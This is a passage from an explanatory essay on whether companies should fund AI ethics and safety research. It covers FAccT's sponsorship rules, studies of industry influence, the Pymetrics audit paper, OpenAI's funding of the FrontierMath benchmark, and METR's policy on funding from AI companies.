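Some of the proposed changes were already in place. The 2023 edition of FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, written for a conference held a month before the review's date, includes the disclaimer and a promise to present the budget at the conference's town hall meeting. Barocas and Hildebrandt had shown the Steering Committee their early findings, so they may have partly influenced this. The same edition dropped the automatic vote on new sponsors, and a vote on them now also requires two objections. It also moved the vetting to before the chairs first contact a company, so they don't have to invite a sponsor and then turn it away.

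After the review, FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* for 2024 added that the final budget would be posted on the conference's Slack, a members' chat service. This is less than the review proposed, because outsiders can't see it. The approval procedure stayed the same, both in 2024 and in the version of the policy online in August 2026. That later version links to the review but has no 20% limit, no quotas and no rule against voting on one's own employer. FAccT may handle some of this in its by-laws or informally. Still, it seems to have adopted the recommendations that required little change and left out the ones that would have restricted who pays and who votes.

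### Sponsors from 2023 to 2026

It is unclear whether Google has sponsored FAccT since the 2022 vote. The known sponsors from these years are companies and philanthropies. Holistic AI (2023), which sells tools for overseeing AI systems, announced that it was sponsoring that year's conference. Microsoft said it was "proud to return" in 2024. Sony may also have sponsored the 2024 meeting, but its page for the event mentions sponsorship only in general terms.

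Foundations gave more than before. MacArthur Foundation's *Association for Computing Machinery* page lists $40,000 for 2023, $25,000 for 2024 and, in 2026, $150,000 over three years. The last grant averages $50,000 a year, five times what MacArthur gave in 2022 but less than a fifth of what companies gave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* records $75,000 in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, so even this money is not independent of the big AI companies.

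Google's researchers have kept the access that Ekstrand promised them in 2021. FAccT lists four programme chairs for 2026, including Michael Madaio of Google and Luke Stark, who had turned down the company's grant. The area chairs include Mitchell, now at the AI company Hugging Face, as well as Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, two of the Google researchers whose names did not appear on the published *Stochastic Parrots* paper.

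People who attend FAccT still disagree about whether it should take corporate money. At the 2025 town hall, a speaker who raised concerns about it got a standing ovation. Dudy, Simson and Long, who were there, ran an online poll that summer in which people could vote on each other's proposals, and they discuss it in *Taking Stock at FAccT* (2026). Of those who voted on a proposal that FAccT refuse sponsorship from big corporations, 34% agreed and 43% disagreed. On a softer proposal, that FAccT take only as much industry money as it needs to operate, 38% agreed and 28% disagreed.

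The 128 participants were volunteers, equal to about 6.5% of the membership of FAccT's main Slack channel, and someone with several devices could have voted more than once. The results can't settle what most members think, but they are a better guide than applause, which doesn't record the people who stayed in their seats. (The study itself used free computing from Google.)

Voters agreed much more about keeping financial support for attendees. Asked whether FAccT should end this support to reduce its reliance on sponsors, 72% said no and 3% said yes. In 2022, travel and accessibility grants alone cost $190,000, slightly more than the conference collected in registration fees.

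## Should companies fund research on the ethics and safety of AI?

Most of the people and groups who turned Google down in 2021 objected to how it had treated its employees. Rediet Abebe, who had founded Black in AI with Gebru, gave a reason for not taking Google's research funding that would apply even to a company that treated its researchers well. At a workshop in December 2020, shortly before she became a professor at Berkeley, she said that one person might manage to keep their work separate from their funding. But if many researchers take money from the same source, VentureBeat reported her saying, there will be "a communal shift toward work that is serving that funding institution".

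### How money can shift a field

Company funding can bias research without anyone being dishonest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this happens, called industrial selection. Researchers already differ in their methods and interests, and a company can fund the ones whose work suits it and then leave them alone. With more money they publish more, get promoted and become the editors and reviewers who judge other people's papers. Drug companies did this by funding heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. A company can also pay for sound research into causes of a problem other than its own products, as Coca-Cola did with the link between obesity and lack of exercise.

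If this is right, it isn't enough for a grant to come without conditions. Stark could have spent his Google award however he liked, but Google still chose who was offered one.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares the big technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in over 400 newspapers, promising to work with the people who protect public health. They also set up a research council with distinguished scientific advisers. In 1986, the council reported that it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and lawyers usually chose the projects. They rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous, and looked for other things to blame for lung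 cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

We know why the tobacco companies did this because lawsuits exposed their internal documents. We have no comparable record for technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that these companies set out to distort research. They also concede that the harm is harder to establish than a death from smoking. They kept the comparison partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because early readers could not see how funding might sway research. Disgust at tobacco companies may help persuade readers, but it isn't evidence about Google.

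"The Grey Hoodie Project" searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Of these, 19 had received money from one of the companies, 14 had not, and 16 gave too little information to tell.

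Abdalla and Abdalla report this as 58%, which is 19 of the 33 professors whose funding they could determine. As a share of all 49, it is 39%. The true figure could be anywhere from 39% to 71%, depending on the 16 unknowns, and higher still if some professors left awards off their CVs. The 58% may be too high, because one grant on a website is enough for a "yes", while a "no" takes something close to a full CV. The same goes for their more dramatic finding that 97% had some financial tie, including student funding and past jobs. That is 32 of 33, or 65% of the 49. (Mohamed Abdalla, a former Google intern, would count as well.)

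These percentages cannot show bias, because the study did not compare the writing of professors with and without company money. A researcher can have a conflict of interest without acting on it, as Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) note in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*. There is also little sign that companies singled out potential critics. Among all AI professors with known funding at the four universities, 48 of 83 had received company money, which is also 58%.

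A later study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing Abebe's claim. It examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support, measured in years.

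These ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This is roughly what one would expect if Abebe is right, since a social media company would presumably rather see its users blamed than its product. But the study can't establish whether companies changed what researchers worked on or chose researchers whose work already suited them. Either would affect the field in much the same way. People who study platforms may also prefer to keep their distance from the companies, in which case the money may not have changed the research.

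### Legitimacy and dependence

A conference sponsor has less control over research than a company that picks its grantees. Barocas and Hildebrandt still found six risks in their review for FAccT:

- Researchers may ask different questions, or frame problems in ways that suit the sponsor.
- They may play down unwelcome results, and the public may trust them less.
- The sponsor gains legitimacy it may not deserve.
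- Some people stay away, because they don't want to endorse the sponsor or don't expect to feel safe.
- The sponsor gets a head start in recruiting.
- A conference that depends on the money will find it hard to refuse the sponsor's demands.

FAccT's rules deal fairly well with direct interference, since sponsors can't choose papers or speakers or decide how the conference spends their money. The rules do less to address legitimacy, recruitment and dependence. Barocas and Hildebrandt add that all six risks apply to foundations too.

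The tobacco industry provides examples of both legitimacy and dependence. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi over the harm done by cigarettes, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the industry's council had supported. In Canada, Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty because law students had helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

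*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argues that companies benefit from FAccT even if they don't influence its programme, because papers published there carry the conference's authority. Its main example is a 2021 FAccT paper that audited hiring software made by Pymetrics. The software scores job applicants by how closely they resemble an employer's successful staff. Researchers at Northeastern University found that it met a US guideline that no group's selection rate should be less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Pymetrics advertised the software as "independently audited", but the company had paid the university team and set the scope of the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

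The published paper disclosed all of this except the advertising, but the reviewers may not have known, because they didn't see the authors' names and FAccT did not yet require full funding disclosures at that stage. The company's control over the scope is the most serious problem, since the four-fifths rule is a narrow test of fairness and the audit did not question it. Young and colleagues also doubt that the team would have submitted a paper with a bad result, but this is speculation. They date the company's post about the audit to May 2020, ten months before the conference, so Pymetrics apparently didn't need FAccT's authority to advertise it.

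They also claim that FAccT "forecloses critique" by presenting company-funded and critical work as equals. This is hard to reconcile with FAccT's decision to publish their paper. Their proposal that activists and advocates make up a much larger share of participants, perhaps a majority, is more persuasive. But many of those people would need help paying for travel, which is one of the main things FAccT spends sponsors' money on.

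### The case for taking the money

Barocas and Hildebrandt make the same point about access. Sponsorship lets a conference charge lower fees and fund more grants, which matters most to students, civil society groups and researchers from poorer countries. They also think a sponsor may pay more attention to the research. This would help when companies must act on the findings for them to make a difference, but it could also lead companies to support only the conferences they find agreeable.

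They also describe sponsorship as a tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. Ideally, they write, governments would collect a real tax and democratically governed bodies would distribute it, but this happens too little in many countries. The comparison is too favorable to sponsors, who, unlike taxpayers, can choose who gets the money, stop paying when the research is unwelcome, and receive a list of potential recruits.

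Their doubts about foundations are more justified. Donors who made their fortunes in technology may still vote on a foundation's board, and the foundation may invest its endowment in the companies whose sponsorship a conference is trying to avoid. Still, a foundation with shares in hundreds of companies has much less reason than Google to care about a paper on Google's products.

Jasmine McNealy, a lawyer and journalism professor at the University of Florida, had recently accepted Google's money for AI ethics research when she spoke to VentureBeat in December 2020. She doubted that universities, especially public ones, would stop taking money from technology companies unless governors and state legislators objected. Her prediction does little to defend the grants, but it is plausible. Stark could refuse Google's money because his department had enough funding.

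Company grants support a fairly small share of AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) examined the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%, while the rest listed no funding. "Companies" here means any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, a much broader category than the 14 companies listed in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. The count excludes unacknowledged funding and the salaries of researchers who work for companies. Even so, it suggests that universities could do a great deal of AI research without company grants, though some researchers would lose most of their funding.

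Google had defended its grants in 2017, after the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, published a list of hundreds of papers that it said Google had "in some way funded". *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research* said that Google required grantees to disclose its support and did not try to shape their later work. Google pointed to three academics on the list who had argued against Google on antitrust, net neutrality and privacy. It also complained that the group would not name its corporate funders, the only known one being Oracle, which was lobbying against Google.

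Google was right that the list was loose. The group's reply, the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*, corrected several errors. Two authors the group had accused of hiding Google's support had in fact disclosed it, and the group removed the papers of a scholar who received no pay from the Google-funded centre she was affiliated with. But the presence of a few critics among the grantees shows only that Google didn't insist on agreement, not whether it tended to pick people who already agreed with it. As Abdalla and Abdalla point out, Google was dismissing a critic because of who had paid for the criticism, which is the same argument people make about Google's own grants.

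### Disclosure, separation and public money

Disclosure is the easiest and least controversial remedy. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to post their full funding and past affiliations online. J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who ran a public technology project at Columbia University, told VentureBeat that AI researchers should disclose financial ties as pharmaceutical researchers do.

Disclosure only works if people comply, and many don't. In the 2026 social media study, only 20% of papers showed a tie to industry, though 49% had one. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered. Writing on AI policy has similar lapses. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites an article on how to regulate AI in which five of the 17 authors had undisclosed positions at for-profit companies.

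Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought in 2025 that most such authors weren't hiding anything, since some acknowledged a company's grant and declared no competing interests in the same paper. They suggested that journals prompt authors several times and retract papers when authors fail to disclose. Young and colleagues proposed a registry of funding for whole labs, departments and universities, because researchers, especially students, often don't know where their lab's money comes from. Either measure would help, but readers would still have to guess how the money affected the research. The Pymetrics paper disclosed its funding and still had the same narrow scope.

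Abdalla and Abdalla would go further and require that anyone who claims to study how these companies' technologies affect society be financially independent of the companies. Companies could still pay for technical research, and AI ethics might move out of computer science departments. Abdurahman disliked that last idea because it would divide "those who create and those who say what you created was bad".

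Researchers need companies' data as well as their money, which is one reason Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an "absolute firewall" between companies and universities. But a company can use access to data to influence research, just as it can use a grant. When Meta worked with outside academics on studies of the 2020 US election, it had to approve all the experimental designs, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Refusing grants would not have helped, but laws requiring companies to give researchers access would, and both papers favour such laws.

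Companies could also pay into a common fund. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest giving to national funding bodies or university departments instead of to individuals. This would stop a company from choosing its grantees, as long as it had no say in how the fund was run. Having eminent scientific advisers did not stop the tobacco council's lawyers from getting their way.

Christina Colclough, who directed the Why Not Lab and advised an international partnership on AI, wanted to make the payments compulsory. She told VentureBeat that companies should pay into a general fund for universities "without you having influence over the conclusions made". Abdurahman and McNealy also supported higher taxes on technology companies, so McNealy evidently did not think grants like hers were the best arrangement. Taxation is the most complete of these remedies because companies could not pick the recipients, threaten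 to withdraw or take credit for giving. But professors and conferences cannot introduce a tax, and governments have their own preferences about what researchers should study.

### Two cases from AI safety

Organisations that test AI systems for their abilities and dangers have a more direct conflict of interest than most professors do, because a company may be paying for a test of its own product.

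FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created to measure what AI models can do. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, up from a previous best of 2%. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems without being told of OpenAI's involvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said most contributors had expected that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test.

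Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI, whose own models were being tested, could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch was holding those back as a check, but had not finished preparing them when the dispute began. OpenAI denied using the problems to develop o3, and there is no evidence that it did, but outsiders had no way to check. A leader of Epoch admitted that the organisation had made mistakes.

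Epoch had approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, so refusing company money might have meant a smaller benchmark or none. Epoch could still have told the mathematicians who was paying and tried to keep the solutions from OpenAI. Other money has since become easier to find. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $70,000 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, and $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. The second grant is nearly 29 times what the FAccT conference cost in 2022.

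METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI companies could lose control of their systems, has been stricter. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on assessing risks, but says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. But METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies.

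This policy makes it harder for METR to compete for staff with the companies it assesses, and Barnes said that their rising pay limited its hiring. METR's supporters include foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. One of the foundations is Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, so some of the money still comes from a technology fortune.

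METR also accepts a large amount of free use of the companies' models. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several companies provided it even when METR was not evaluating them. If METR raised enough money, it could pay for this use instead, but it would still need a company's permission to test its unreleased models.
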